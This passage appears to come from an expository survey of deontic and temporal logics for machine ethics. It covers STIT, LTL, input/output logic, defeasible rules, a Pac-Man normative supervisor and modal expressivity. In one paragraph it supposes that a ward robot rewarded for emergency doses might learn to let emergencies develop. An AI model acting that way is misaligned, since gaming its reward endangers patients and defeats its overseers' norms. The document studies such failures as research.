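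Given this premise, O* implies that R1 maintains life support and R2 gives the drug, which is the best outcome. O fails because it gives R1 no duty, so R1 might still end its patient's life. Under J*, the same reasoning proves that the worst outcome occurs, in which one patient dies and the other is left in pain.

The example shows how humans could compare codes before installing one, but it makes little use of the distinctive feature of Horty's logic, which is that it derives duties from the values of histories. The codes instead state the robots' duties as premises. Bringsjord and colleagues also say that readers can check the reasoning with an ordinary first-order prover by encoding the deontic operators as functions, much as Lokhorst did. According to Shea-Blymyer, Murakami herself argued that this version of the logic, which has no operators for time or conditional duties, is essentially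 SDL and has the same paradoxes. Bringsjord and colleagues end with a version of Chisholm's paradox about a surgeon and concede that their method does not yet cover what a robot should do once someone has violated a duty.

### After a violation

Horty's full logic has conditional duties, which compare only the histories in which the condition is true. Shea-Blymyer applies them to a rule that a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and any other fence 7, the owner ought to have no fence, and ought to have a white one on the condition that there is a fence. The two duties remain consistent even if the owner is putting up a fence.

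Branching time also provides the record of settled facts that the ward robot needed for S1. After the injection, every remaining history contains the dose, so a duty to report that is conditional on a dose becomes unconditional.

The original prohibition lapses at the same point. If it is settled that there is a fence, every choice guarantees one, so the owner ought to see to it that there is a fence. This contradicts the rule against fences, so the logic cannot keep the rule in force. Shea-Blymyer considers this a flaw, because people can reason about norms they can no longer meet. On the ward, a designer could use a past-tense operator to record that unit 7 ought not to have given the dose.

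Duties also don't automatically carry over from one moment to the next. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, it seems that she ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that this follows only in models where, in effect, all her optimal choices after the missed visit include going tomorrow. They also prove that a duty to ensure that something eventually happens carries over if the agent chooses optimally and the thing cannot happen yet. But by choosing optimally, the agent has already guaranteed that the thing will happen, so it can no longer break the duty. If designers want a robot's duties to persist after it neglects them, they have to build this into the values of the histories.

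### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Horty's logic, with added temporal operators, to formalise part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that would supposedly prevent all accidents if every car followed them. One rule is "Do not hit someone from behind". A designer could write that the car ought to see to it that there is no such collision, but this duty lapses once a collision is inevitable. The designer could instead write that the car ought to refrain from deliberatively seeing to it that there is a collision. This duty never lapses, but a car can satisfy it while taking a large risk, as long as its choice does not make a collision certain.

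"Right-of-way is given, not taken" is harder to formalise. If it means that a car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone gives way to it, then a car that cannot stop on a wet road ought to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find this unreasonable and write instead that the car ought to see to it that, whenever it has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed. But that condition is equivalent to "it has been granted right of way or it does not proceed", so the new version seems to have the same problem, since a car that cannot stop ought to see to it that it has been granted right of way.

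They also criticise the principle that a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. A car that brakes repeatedly might cause two cars behind it to collide. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that the principle allows cars to facilitate other people's accidents. The objection is sensible, but the formal argument supports it only partly, because the STIT operator applies only if the car's choice guarantees the accident, and repeated braking usually just makes one more likely.

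Their program checks whether a car has a given duty. Engineers often model a controller as an automaton with states, actions and numerical weights on its transitions, and all its possible runs together form a STIT tree. The program finds the best and worst values that each available action could lead to, then discards any dominated action, meaning one whose best value is lower than another action's worst value. It uses an existing model checker to test whether the remaining actions guarantee what the duty requires. In the original painkiller example, the best value of withholding the drug equals the worst value of giving it, so the program would keep both actions and find no duty to give the drug.

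Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller for highway driving. The car has no duty to ensure that it never collides, because another driver could always hit it. They then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another driver is aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car has a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. With different weights, refusing to yield becomes optimal, the duty disappears, and the car is now permitted to drive aggressively. Engineers can use the program to check what duties their weights imply, but not whether those weights are morally right.

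### Linear temporal logic

Engineers who verify software often use a simpler language, linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one run of a system as a sequence of states. Its operators include X ("in the next state"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example, G(dose → F report) means that every unapproved dose is eventually followed by a report.

LTL is popular because mature tools support it. A model checker can test whether every possible run of a system model satisfies a formula, and it usually produces a run that violates the formula if there is one. A monitor can check the same formula while the system runs. But LTL has no operators for choice or obligation, so it can express that a report follows but not that the robot saw to it or ought to have done so.

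LTL's operators resemble deontic ones. "Always p" is equivalent to "not eventually not p", just as "p is obligatory" is equivalent to "not-p is not permitted". Governatori thinks tools for checking legal compliance have relied on this "surface similarity". Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that an obligation is not a statement about what will happen, so LTL may be unsuitable for real-life norms.

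His example is an imaginary privacy law about two kinds of data. Collecting the first kind is forbidden without a court order, although a company can make up for a breach by destroying the data. Collecting the second kind is forbidden unless the company is permitted to collect the first. Suppose a company without a court order collects the first kind, destroys it, and then collects the second kind. It never had permission to collect either. But if "permitted" means "eventually happens", collecting the first kind counts as permitted because it happened, so collecting the second kind is legal too.

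Alechina (2016) replies in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the example discredits only this translation, and that LTL can still specify which runs comply with the law. For instance, G(second → order) forbids collecting the second kind of data without a court order, and the company's run violates it. Alechina adds that a realistic law would set a deadline for destroying the data instead of requiring the company to destroy it "eventually".

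Her reply works if expressivity means definability, at least for this law, because LTL can separate compliant runs from non-compliant ones. Governatori has the better case if expressivity means being able to state the law directly. The formula mentions a court order but not permission, so an engineer has to work out in advance what the law permits. If legislators added another ground for permission, the engineer would have to find and rewrite every formula that depended on that permission.

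S1 causes a similar difficulty. Its two norms could be written as G(¬dose) and G(dose → F report), but any run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, because it contains no unapproved dose. If an engineer joins them into one requirement, a run with a reported dose and a run with a concealed one both fail it. Checking the formulas separately distinguishes these runs, but the formulas do not show that the second norm is meant for cases where the robot has violated the first.

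A designer can avoid these translations by combining a deontic logic with a temporal one. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes several such combinations. A temporal obligation in these logics typically requires one thing to happen or hold before another, so the designer can write that unit 7 ought to report before the shift ends.

### Verifying language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on large language models. Because an agent's plan usually ends, researchers often use a version of LTL for finite runs. The survey also notes that standard temporal logics treat a property as either satisfied or not, which makes them a poor fit for language models, whose behaviour is partly random.

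*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) combines LTL with hooks in the agent's software so that a program can check a record of the agent's actions. For a hospital agent, the formula ¬give U approve would forbid giving a drug until someone approves it. With the usual definition of "until", the formula also requires that approval eventually come, so an agent that correctly withheld a drug nobody approved would fail the check.

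*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines obligation, agency and step-by-step time. In its models, a system's state consists of the states of its agents and their environment, which is closer to how engineers describe software than a tree of moments is. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm that decides several deontic STIT logics with more than one agent, although some STIT logics for groups are undecidable.

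### Doing without belief and intention

The logics used for the hospital robots and the self-driving cars have no operators for belief or intention and no first-person term, so they cannot express S2's belief about a duty or S3's knowledge about oneself. By the Rensselaer group's standard, they lack most of what a moral agent needs.

Their defenders can reply that they are checking a machine's conduct from outside. An engineer who wants to know whether a car has a duty to yield needs a model of the car's actions and their results. The engineer can refer to the car by name even if the car cannot refer to itself. The deliberative operator also captures part of what people mean by doing something on purpose, because it requires the agent to guarantee a result that was not already settled. It does not capture motive, so it would treat the Rensselaer group's two dog-hitting cars alike, which may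 be acceptable to a road-safety regulator.

Ignorance is a more serious problem. Suppose unit 7 has two unlabelled vials, with a painkiller in the left one and salt water in the right. Using the left vial dominates using the right, so unit 7 ought to use the left vial, even though it cannot know this. A designer who wants duties that a robot can act on needs to represent what the robot knows. Shea-Blymyer cites extensions of Horty's logic that do this, by Horty alone and with Eric Pacuit. Researchers can therefore add knowledge to a logic of action without adding intention or a first-person term.

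## The view that norms are rules, not modal operators

A notice on a ward door reads "Staff must wash their hands." Staff can obey the notice or ignore it, but it would be odd to call it false. "This ward requires staff to wash their hands," however, is a statement about the ward, and it is false if the ward has no such rule. The survey *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) says that most presentations of deontic logic seem to ignore this distinction and treat norms as true or false.

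In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out a difficulty with the idea that norms cannot be true. Logicians usually say that a conclusion follows if it must be true whenever the premises are, so nothing should follow from norms. Yet people do reason with them. A nurse who has to give medication to every patient on a list, and sees Ann's name on it, concludes that she has to give medication to Ann.

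Norm-based logics avoid the difficulty by keeping norms separate from formulas and treating them as rules for getting from facts to obligations. The logic computes which obligations a set of rules yields in a given situation. On this view, ranking logics by their modal operators measures the wrong thing. The simplest norm-based logics have no operator for "ought", so the ranking would place them level with propositional logic, although they can handle contrary-to-duty norms that SDL cannot. A better test would be what a logic does when rules interact, for example when one rule triggers or overrides another.

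### Input/output logic

*Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2000) represents a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a situation and x is what the norm requires in it. A set of norms G then works like a lookup table (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008, *The Input/Output Logic Framework*). For a set of facts A, G(A) contains the x from every pair (a, x) in G whose a is in A.

A bare lookup is too literal. If a norm applies when the patient is in pain, and the record contains only "the patient is in pain and awake", the lookup finds nothing. The simplest operation therefore uses classical logic before and after it:

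out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Cn(A) is everything that follows from A. The program draws all the consequences of the facts, looks up the norms they trigger, and draws all the consequences of what those norms require. *Input/output logic* (Parent, van der Torre and Sun, 2015) calls this semantics "operational rather than truth-functional", because the procedure gives "obligatory" its meaning.

If norms are rules, facts do not automatically become duties. In system E, by contrast, O(q/q) is a theorem, since all the best q-worlds are q-worlds. It implies, for example, that given an unapproved dose, there ought to be an unapproved dose. A logician can read this harmlessly as holding the dose fixed, but it is awkward to include in a robot's list of duties.

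Makinson and van der Torre's out₂ adds reasoning by cases to the simplest operation, out₁. If the robot knows only that a patient has either pain or a fever, and the norms require it to call the supervisor in either case, out₂ yields the call but out₁ does not. Their out₃ instead adds reuse of outputs. Suppose unit 7 ought to call the supervisor if a patient is in pain, and ought to log the call if it makes one. Given pain, out₁ yields only the call, but out₃ also yields the log entry. This is useful for planning, although a robot that never calls would still have a duty to log a call.

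The operation out₄ has both features. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* presents them as rules for deriving new pairs. Reasoning by cases derives (a ∨ b, x) from (a, x) and (b, x), and reuse derives (a, y) from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y). Each of the four operations also has a variant that includes the input in the output, making eight in all. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* notes that the strongest of these collapses into classical logic. A norm (a, x) then works just like "if a, then x", so the logic no longer distinguishes facts from duties.

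### Three rules worked by hand

The ward's version of Chisholm's problem needs three norms, with g for "the robot gives the drug without approval" and r for "the robot reports an unapproved dose":

- n1: (⊤, ¬g)
- n2: (¬g, ¬r)
- n3: (g, r)

With no facts as input, only n1 applies directly, because its condition is a logical truth. Under out₁, the robot ought not to give the drug (¬g). Out₃ reuses ¬g as an input, which triggers n2, so the robot also ought not to file a report.

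When the input is g, out₁ triggers n1 and n3 but not n2, so the robot ought not to have given the drug and ought to report it. These duties do not contradict each other, although the first contradicts the facts. The result is worse under out₃, because the output ¬g also becomes an input and triggers n2, so the robot ought to report and ought not to report.

Makinson and van der Torre's remedy, in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), is to cut the set of norms back until its output is consistent with a set of constraints. In contrary-to-duty cases, the constraints are the facts. The program looks for the largest subsets of norms that pass this test. Any subset containing n1 fails, because its output includes ¬g and the robot has already given the drug. The only largest subset is therefore {n2, n3}. The fact g triggers n3, so the robot ought to report. *A Reduction of Input/Output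 Logics to SAT* (2025) gets the matching result for Chisholm's own example, in which the man who stays at home ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

The final output no longer contains the prohibition, much as the rule against fences lapsed in Horty's logic of action. But n1 remains in the code, and a program can record that the robot broke it by comparing the unconstrained output with the facts.

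Some sets of norms have several largest subsets without conflicts. If one norm requires the robot to wake a patient for her tablets and another requires it to let her sleep, either norm can stay but not both. A program that accepts only the duties every subset yields requires neither, while one that accepts the duties any subset yields requires both. Neither method identifies the more important norm. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* also reports that constrained input/output logic has no known proof theory, so a robot has no established way to show an inspector a step-by-step derivation of its duties.

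If expressivity means definability, logics based on rules and logics that rank worlds overlap considerably, more than this dispute suggests. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* embeds its own logic, which ranks worlds by goodness and normality, into constrained input/output logic. The existing translations of unconstrained input/output logics into modal logics, which HOL can encode, are further evidence of this overlap. The case for rules is stronger when it rests on how directly a designer can write and revise a code of norms.

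### Defeasible deontic logic

Guido Governatori, whose criticism of linear temporal logic also concerned legal norms, helped to develop a logic with built-in exceptions and priorities. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, use its propositional version, which has three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | → | The conclusion follows without exception |
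| Defeasible | ⇒ | The conclusion follows unless there is evidence to the contrary |
| Defeater | ⇝ | Blocks an opposing conclusion but establishes no duty of its own |

Each rule also has a label. C marks a constitutive rule, which defines what counts as what, such as "morphine counts as an opioid". O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is an obligation. A superiority relation, written >, gives some rules priority over others.

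To prove a duty, the program finds a strict or defeasible rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. It derives the duty only if each of these rules either fails to apply or loses to a stronger applicable rule that supports the duty.

The logic has two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if the program cannot derive a prohibition, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly makes an exception for it. The difference may matter to an inspector, because a missing norm produces weak permissions by accident.

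### S5 with and without defeasible rules

S5 says that the approval rule gives way in an emergency. With e for "there is an emergency", two rules express it:

- approval: ⇒O ¬g
- exception: e ⇝O g

On a quiet night only the approval rule applies, so the robot ought not to give the drug without approval. In an emergency the defeater also applies. The approval rule has no priority over the defeater, so the program cannot derive the prohibition. The robot may give the drug, and doing so breaches no unconditional duty, whereas in the dyadic version of S5 it would.

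S5 does not say that the robot *has to* give the drug. A hospital that wanted this could add a defeasible rule:

- rescue: e ⇒O g, with rescue > approval

In an emergency, the approval rule is an argument against the new duty, but the rescue rule outranks it, so the robot ought to give the drug. Without the priority, each rule would block the other and the program would derive neither duty. If the hospital later decided that an allergy should rule out the drug even in an emergency, a designer could add "allergy ⇒O ¬g" and rank it above both the exception and the rescue rule, without changing the existing rules.

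A plain encoding in SDL fails. It expresses the approval rule as O¬g and the exception as e → ¬O¬g. When e is true, modus ponens gives ¬O¬g, which contradicts O¬g. If the hospital requires the dose and the designer writes e → Og instead, the robot then has conflicting duties, Og and O¬g, which axiom D rules out.

The designer can fix this by writing the exception into the rule, as ¬e → O¬g, but must then edit the rule again for each new exception. More seriously, the robot now has to establish that there is no emergency before it can derive the prohibition. If the ward's alarm system fails and the robot cannot tell whether there is an emergency, it cannot prove that the unapproved dose is forbidden. The defeasible version keeps the prohibition until there is evidence of an emergency.

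The logic also handles S1. If the robot gives the drug on a quiet night, the approval rule still yields O¬g, and a further rule, g ⇒O r, yields Or. Each conclusion is a single literal (an atomic sentence or its negation), so the program never merges the two duties into a duty to refrain and report. It also lacks SDL's consequence rule, which turned a duty to report the dose into a duty to give it. However, the language is limited, and the propositional version needs a separate rule for each patient and drug to express S4's "every patient".

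### Horty's logic of reasons

John Horty, who added obligation to STIT logic, also sets out a logic of rules in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Its rules, called defaults, supply reasons. A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions already drawn, and the premise then counts as a reason for the default's conclusion. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* lists Horty's earlier work on nonmonotonic logic among the candidates for a new standard in deontic logic.

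A stable set of defaults determines what an agent ought to do. A set is stable if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered, do not conflict with the conclusions the set already supports, and do not lose to a stronger triggered default for the opposite. Suppose a robot has one default that favours waiting for approval before giving a drug, and a stronger one that favours giving the drug in an emergency. In an emergency, the set containing only the first default is unstable because the second defeats the first. The set containing only the second is stable, so the robot ought to give the drug.

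When a stronger reason outweighs the approval rule, the robot still has a reason to wait, and it may owe the supervisor an explanation. Horty also allows one default to remove another from consideration. If somebody has stolen the supervisor's password, an order sent from her account is no reason at all to give a drug. The English wording of S5 doesn't specify whether an emergency outweighs the approval rule or removes it from consideration, so a designer formalising S5 has to decide.

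When two defaults conflict and neither has priority, there are two stable sets. Horty offers one account on which the agent has both duties and another on which it has only the duties that every stable set supports. His logic therefore allows moral dilemmas, which an axiom of SDL rules out.

### The Pac-Man supervisor

The most thoroughly tested machine application of defeasible deontic logic is a supervisor for a program that plays the arcade game *Pac-Man*. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) described the first version, and the 2022 paper tested it more fully. The player is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which moves earn the most points. Pac-Man collects food in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After he eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200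 points each. The researchers stipulated that eating ghosts is unethical, and their "vegan" norm forbids it.

The supervisor sits between the agent's perception of the maze and its choice of a move:

1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts.
2. It adds constitutive rules that connect the norm to the controls. For example, if a scared ghost is within range to the north and Pac-Man ought not to eat it, he ought not to move north.
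3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves are forbidden.
4. The agent chooses the best of the remaining moves according to what it has learned.

If every move is forbidden, the supervisor finds the lesser evil by treating each move in turn as obligatory. It scores the move by counting the rules that apply and subtracting those that are defeated, then recommends the moves with the highest score. The theory for each game state rarely had more than 50 rules, and in the vegan tests SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds on a laptop.

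These are the 2022 results over 1,000 games for an agent that had learned to eat ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

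The vegan norm cut the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043, and Pac-Man won almost as often. In nearly all the remaining violations, according to the supervisor's records, Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts, so every available move might mean eating one. In early tests, violations also occurred when Pac-Man and a ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same time, the ghost became scared, and Pac-Man ate it. No rule applied because the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move.

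The last row of the table shows a weakness of adding norms to an agent that has already learned to play. The agent kept favouring moves towards power pellets, and the supervisor kept removing those moves. The next best move was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could remain stuck until a ghost ate him.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested a contrary-to-duty norm, under which Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost. In a position where every move was forbidden, the supervisor now recommended only stopping, since moving east or west would break both norms.

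In a test of permissions, a defeater allowed Pac-Man to eat more ghosts for the rest of the game once he had broken the vegan norm. Over 1,000 games he committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. According to the researchers, the extra points influenced the learning module, which led Pac-Man into more positions where he could not avoid eating a ghost. This matters for S5 because a ward robot that kept learning and earned rewards for emergency doses might learn to let emergencies develop, even though the exception was sensible and the logic applied it correctly.

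### From filtering moves to penalising violations

Later work moved the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes an agent trained with the supervisor's judgements on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, under a duty of "benevolence". Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added violation counting to this method. Other researchers kept the filter but changed the logic. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) presents a supervisor that uses an answer-set program instead of SPINdle.

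In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) describe each norm by the conditions under which an agent violates it, written in linear temporal logic for finite runs, and subtract points from the agent's reward for every violation. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combined this method with neural networks. Their vegan agents ate an average of 0.0009 ghosts per game when they learned from images of the screen, and 0.005 or 0.009, depending on the learning algorithm, when they learned from a list of features such as the ghosts' positions. Agents without norms ate more than 3.6. Under the 2022 supervisor, agents had eaten 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the agent, but in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid.

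The 2026 agents also faced conflicting norms. One required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before he scored 100 points, and it generally took priority over the vegan norm. The better of two learning algorithms broke the first norm in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the minimum of one that this norm requires. The other algorithm won only 18% of its games. When the researchers added a contrary-to-duty norm requiring Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost, the better algorithm almost always obeyed it. Agents that learned from images of the screen did not master the conflicting norms.

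These results are better than the supervisor's, but they only partly support the rule-based view. Each norm still has its own penalty, but the method drops the defeasible logic and replaces its priorities with numerical weights. To find suitable weights, the researchers ran 100 trials for each set of norms and trained five agents per trial. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so the largest searches would need about 2,500 core-hours. In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues had objected to building norms into training because any change to the norms means retraining from scratch. The supervisor could accept a new rule between games, and its log recorded which rules it had applied.

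### Beliefs about duties

None of the Pac-Man norms refers to anyone's beliefs, but S2 includes the robot's belief that it ought to obey the supervisor. In input/output logic, the duty to obey is the pair (⊤, obey). An operator such as "the robot believes that" applies to formulas, and a pair is not a formula, so the logic cannot express this belief. A program can compute that the robot ought to obey, but its designer cannot write a rule whose condition is that the robot *believes* it ought to. The Rensselaer group's rule from obligation to intention has this kind of condition.

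Defeasible deontic logic has part of what S2 needs, because its rules may contain modal literals, which are literals with a modal operator in front. The Pac-Man rule about moving north has one among its conditions, the duty not to eat the ghost. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo proposed a defeasible logic of beliefs, intentions and norms in 2008, although Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2021 that such proposals had remained theoretical. But S2 needs two operators, one for belief and one for the obligation inside it, and a modal literal of the kind used for Pac-Man has only one. A designer who nests the operators also needs rules for how they interact.

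Input/output logic can instead take a richer base logic, which changes only the logic used before and after the lookup between conditions and duties. *Obligations and permissions, algebraically* (2024) allows any "selfextensional" logic as the base, meaning one in which a formula can always be replaced with a logically equivalent one. Many modal logics qualify, so a designer could write S2 as a formula with operators for belief and obligation, and use it as the condition of a norm. A logic of hyperintensional belief would not qualify, because it does not allow this replacement.

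The "ought" inside the robot's belief then belongs to the base logic and has no automatic connection with the norms in the code. This is partly an advantage, since the robot may be wrong about its duties. But the designer now has to choose modal operators and explain when "the robot ought to obey" is true, which the norm-based approach was meant to avoid.

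## Do intensional operators add expressive power?

Norm-based logics struggle with S2 because they have no natural way to represent a belief about a duty. The Rensselaer group argues that adding a belief predicate to an extensional language as a remedy leads to contradictions when one thing has two descriptions. If no first-order language can avoid these contradictions, then operators such as "believes that" and "ought" let designers state things that they cannot state in first-order logic. Logicians' standard reply is to add possible worlds to the objects that a first-order language can refer to, and replace each operator with a quantifier over worlds.

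### The owner of the knife

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set out their argument in an appendix to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An agent, a, knows that the killer is the person who owns the knife. It does not know that Moe is the killer, but Moe does own the knife. If "knows" is a first-order predicate K, a short proof follows:

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))), a premise
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)), a premise
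3. Moe = owner(knife), a premise
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from 1 and 3
5. A contradiction, from 2 and 4

The premises describe an ordinary case of ignorance, so they should be consistent. The mistake is in line 4, which replaces one description of Moe with another.

A first-order predicate applies to names, not sentences, so "Killer(Moe)" in line 2 must name a proposition rather than be the sentence "Moe is the killer". Killer is therefore a function that takes a person and returns a proposition about them. A function returns only one result for each person, and Moe is the knife's owner, so the agent cannot know the proposition under one description and not know it under the other.

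S2 has the same problem when a designer writes it with a belief predicate, as Bel(u, obl(obeyed(s))). If n names the night nurse, s = n yields Bel(u, obl(obeyed(n))). If the designer has also recorded that unit 7 has no such belief, a theorem prover can find the contradiction. Otherwise, the theory stays consistent but wrongly implies that the robot has the belief, which is harder to notice. When someone the robot knows only as the night nurse tells it to stop an infusion, the theory predicts that the robot will think it ought to obey, but it may not think so.

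Such errors would matter for a later version of the doctrine of double effect. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) requires the agent to *believe* that its action is not forbidden and that the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. Suppose unit 7 believes that it may give the drug in the blue vial, but does not know that the manufacturer has recalled that drug. A belief predicate would imply that unit 7 believes it may give the recalled drug. An engineer who relied on this would wrongly conclude that the robot was reckless, when it only lacked information about the recall.

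The argument applies only where things have more than one name. The means test in the 2017 double-effect program relies on the "unique names assumption", which says that at most one name or expression refers to each object. Line 3 cannot be true under this assumption, because "Moe" and "owner(knife)" refer to the same man. The paper also gives a more complicated test for cases in which the assumption fails, but its trolley problems do not need it. A hospital could satisfy the assumption for patients by giving each one a single number. This would be harder with job descriptions, since "the supervisor" and "the night nurse" may refer to one person tonight and two people tomorrow.

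### Concepts as objects

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also say that their 2012 article *Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?* describes a series of stronger first-order schemes for knowledge and belief that still lead to inconsistency. This counts against those schemes but does not show that every first-order scheme fails.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed one that avoids line 4. His draft *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (1977) treats concepts as objects alongside the things they are concepts of, and uses them to formalise knowledge, belief, wanting and necessity without modal operators. On the ward, a designer could let Supervisor and NightNurse name two concepts and let denot map each concept to the person who fits it. Then denot(Supervisor) = denot(NightNurse) is true tonight, but Supervisor = NightNurse is false. If the robot's belief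 involves the concept Supervisor, the designer therefore cannot validly replace it with NightNurse in first-order logic.

The difficulty is that the designer has to supply axioms for the concepts, for example to settle whether an agent that believes a conjunction also believes each part of it. The rules of a modal logic of belief already settle this.

Lokhorst's names for events solve a different part of the problem. His extended calculus lets one exchange provably equivalent sentences inside "obligatory", but not sentences that merely have the same truth value. SDL's O behaves the same way, but this does not help with S2, where the difficulty is that one person has two names.

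### The standard translation

SDL's truth clause for obligation, as *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) writes it, uses only "every", "if" and a relation R from each world to the worlds acceptable relative to it. First-order logic can already express all three. The standard translation applies such clauses to each part of a modal formula, starting from the outside:

| Modal formula, at world w | First-order translation |
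|---|---|
| r ("the robot reports") | Report(w) |
| ¬r | ¬Report(w) |
| Or | ∀v (R(w, v) → Report(v)) |
| OOr | ∀v (R(w, v) → ∀z (R(v, z) → Report(z))) |

Benzmüller and colleagues build this translation into their embeddings in HOL, so they do not need a separate program to carry it out.

Some researchers write obligations in this form from the start. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses the situation calculus, a theory of action that treats situations as objects. Its formula for "it is obligatory in situation s to have door d locked" is:

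∀s′ (O(s′, s) → locked(d, s′))

Here O(s′, s) means that situation s′ is acceptable relative to situation s. This relation is a fluent, so which situations are acceptable can change as agents act.

### S2 with worlds as objects

S2 needs one relation for belief and another for obligation. Let Bel(w, v) mean that world v is compatible with everything unit 7 believes at w, and let Acc(v, z) mean that z is acceptable relative to v. As in HOL, the two job descriptions become functions of worlds, so sup(v) is the supervisor at v and nurse(v) is the night nurse there. The robot's belief is then:

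∀v (Bel(w, v) → ∀z (Acc(v, z) → Obeys(u, sup(v), z)))

In every world v compatible with unit 7's beliefs, every acceptable world is one in which the robot obeys sup(v), the person it takes to be the supervisor. One woman has both jobs tonight, so sup(w) = nurse(w). But replacing sup(v) with nurse(v) requires the two functions to agree at every such v, and S2 does not imply this.

The bad inference fails in a model with three worlds. At w, the actual world, Dana is both the supervisor and the night nurse. The only world compatible with the robot's beliefs is v, where Dana is the supervisor and Lee is the night nurse. The only world acceptable relative to v is z, where the robot obeys Dana and ignores Lee. The formula above and sup(w) = nurse(w) are both true at w, but the formula becomes false if nurse(v) replaces sup(v).

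The knife argument fails for the same reason. The agent knows that the knife's owner is the killer, which means that owner(knife, v) is the killer at every world v compatible with its knowledge. At the actual world Moe owns the knife and is the killer, and at another compatible world someone else owns it and is the killer. All three premises are true in this model, so once the owner depends on the world, no valid first-order proof can derive a contradiction from them.

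The translation also separates readings that the English sentence does not distinguish. With sup(w) in place of sup(v), the belief is about Dana herself, however she is described, so sup(w) can validly be replaced with nurse(w), because Dana is in fact the night nurse. With sup(z), the robot believes that it ought to obey whoever is the supervisor in the acceptable worlds, even if the hospital appoints someone new. A quantified modal logic can express the same three readings by moving a quantifier inside or outside the operators. Either way, a designer has to find out which reading the hospital intends.

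### Bisimulation

First-order logic with worlds as objects can define everything that propositional modal logic can, and more. In the 1970s, the logician Johan van Benthem proved a theorem that identifies the difference exactly.

The theorem uses a bisimulation, which links the worlds of one model with those of another. Linked worlds must make the same atomic sentences true. If one of them has an arrow to some world, the other must have an arrow to a world linked with the one that the first arrow leads to. In a deontic model, the arrows lead from each world to the worlds acceptable relative to it.

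One model has a single world, with an arrow back to itself. A second model has two worlds, each with an arrow to the other but not to itself. The robot files its report in all three worlds, and there are no other atomic facts. Linking the single world with both worlds in the second model gives a bisimulation. Someone who could see only the facts at the current world and move only along arrows could never tell which model they were in, since every arrow leads to a world in which the robot reports. The truth value of an SDL formula depends only on the same information, because evaluating each O means moving one step along the arrows. Every SDL formula therefore has the same truth value at all three worlds.

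The first-order formula R(w, w), "this world is acceptable relative to itself", is true on the left and false on the right. It distinguishes worlds that SDL cannot, so no SDL formula is equivalent to it. Van Benthem's theorem is that a first-order formula about a single world has an equivalent in basic modal logic if and only if it never distinguishes worlds that a bisimulation links.

R(w, w) means roughly that everything that ought to be so tonight is so, which a hospital might want to assert. SDL can test duties one at a time with formulas such as Or → r. The robot passes every such test in the right-hand diagram, but no single SDL formula expresses that all of tonight's duties are met. Kanger and Anderson's constant for "all normative demands are met" does express this, which suggests that it adds expressive power to SDL even though their translation preserves SDL's theorems.

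### What the operators add

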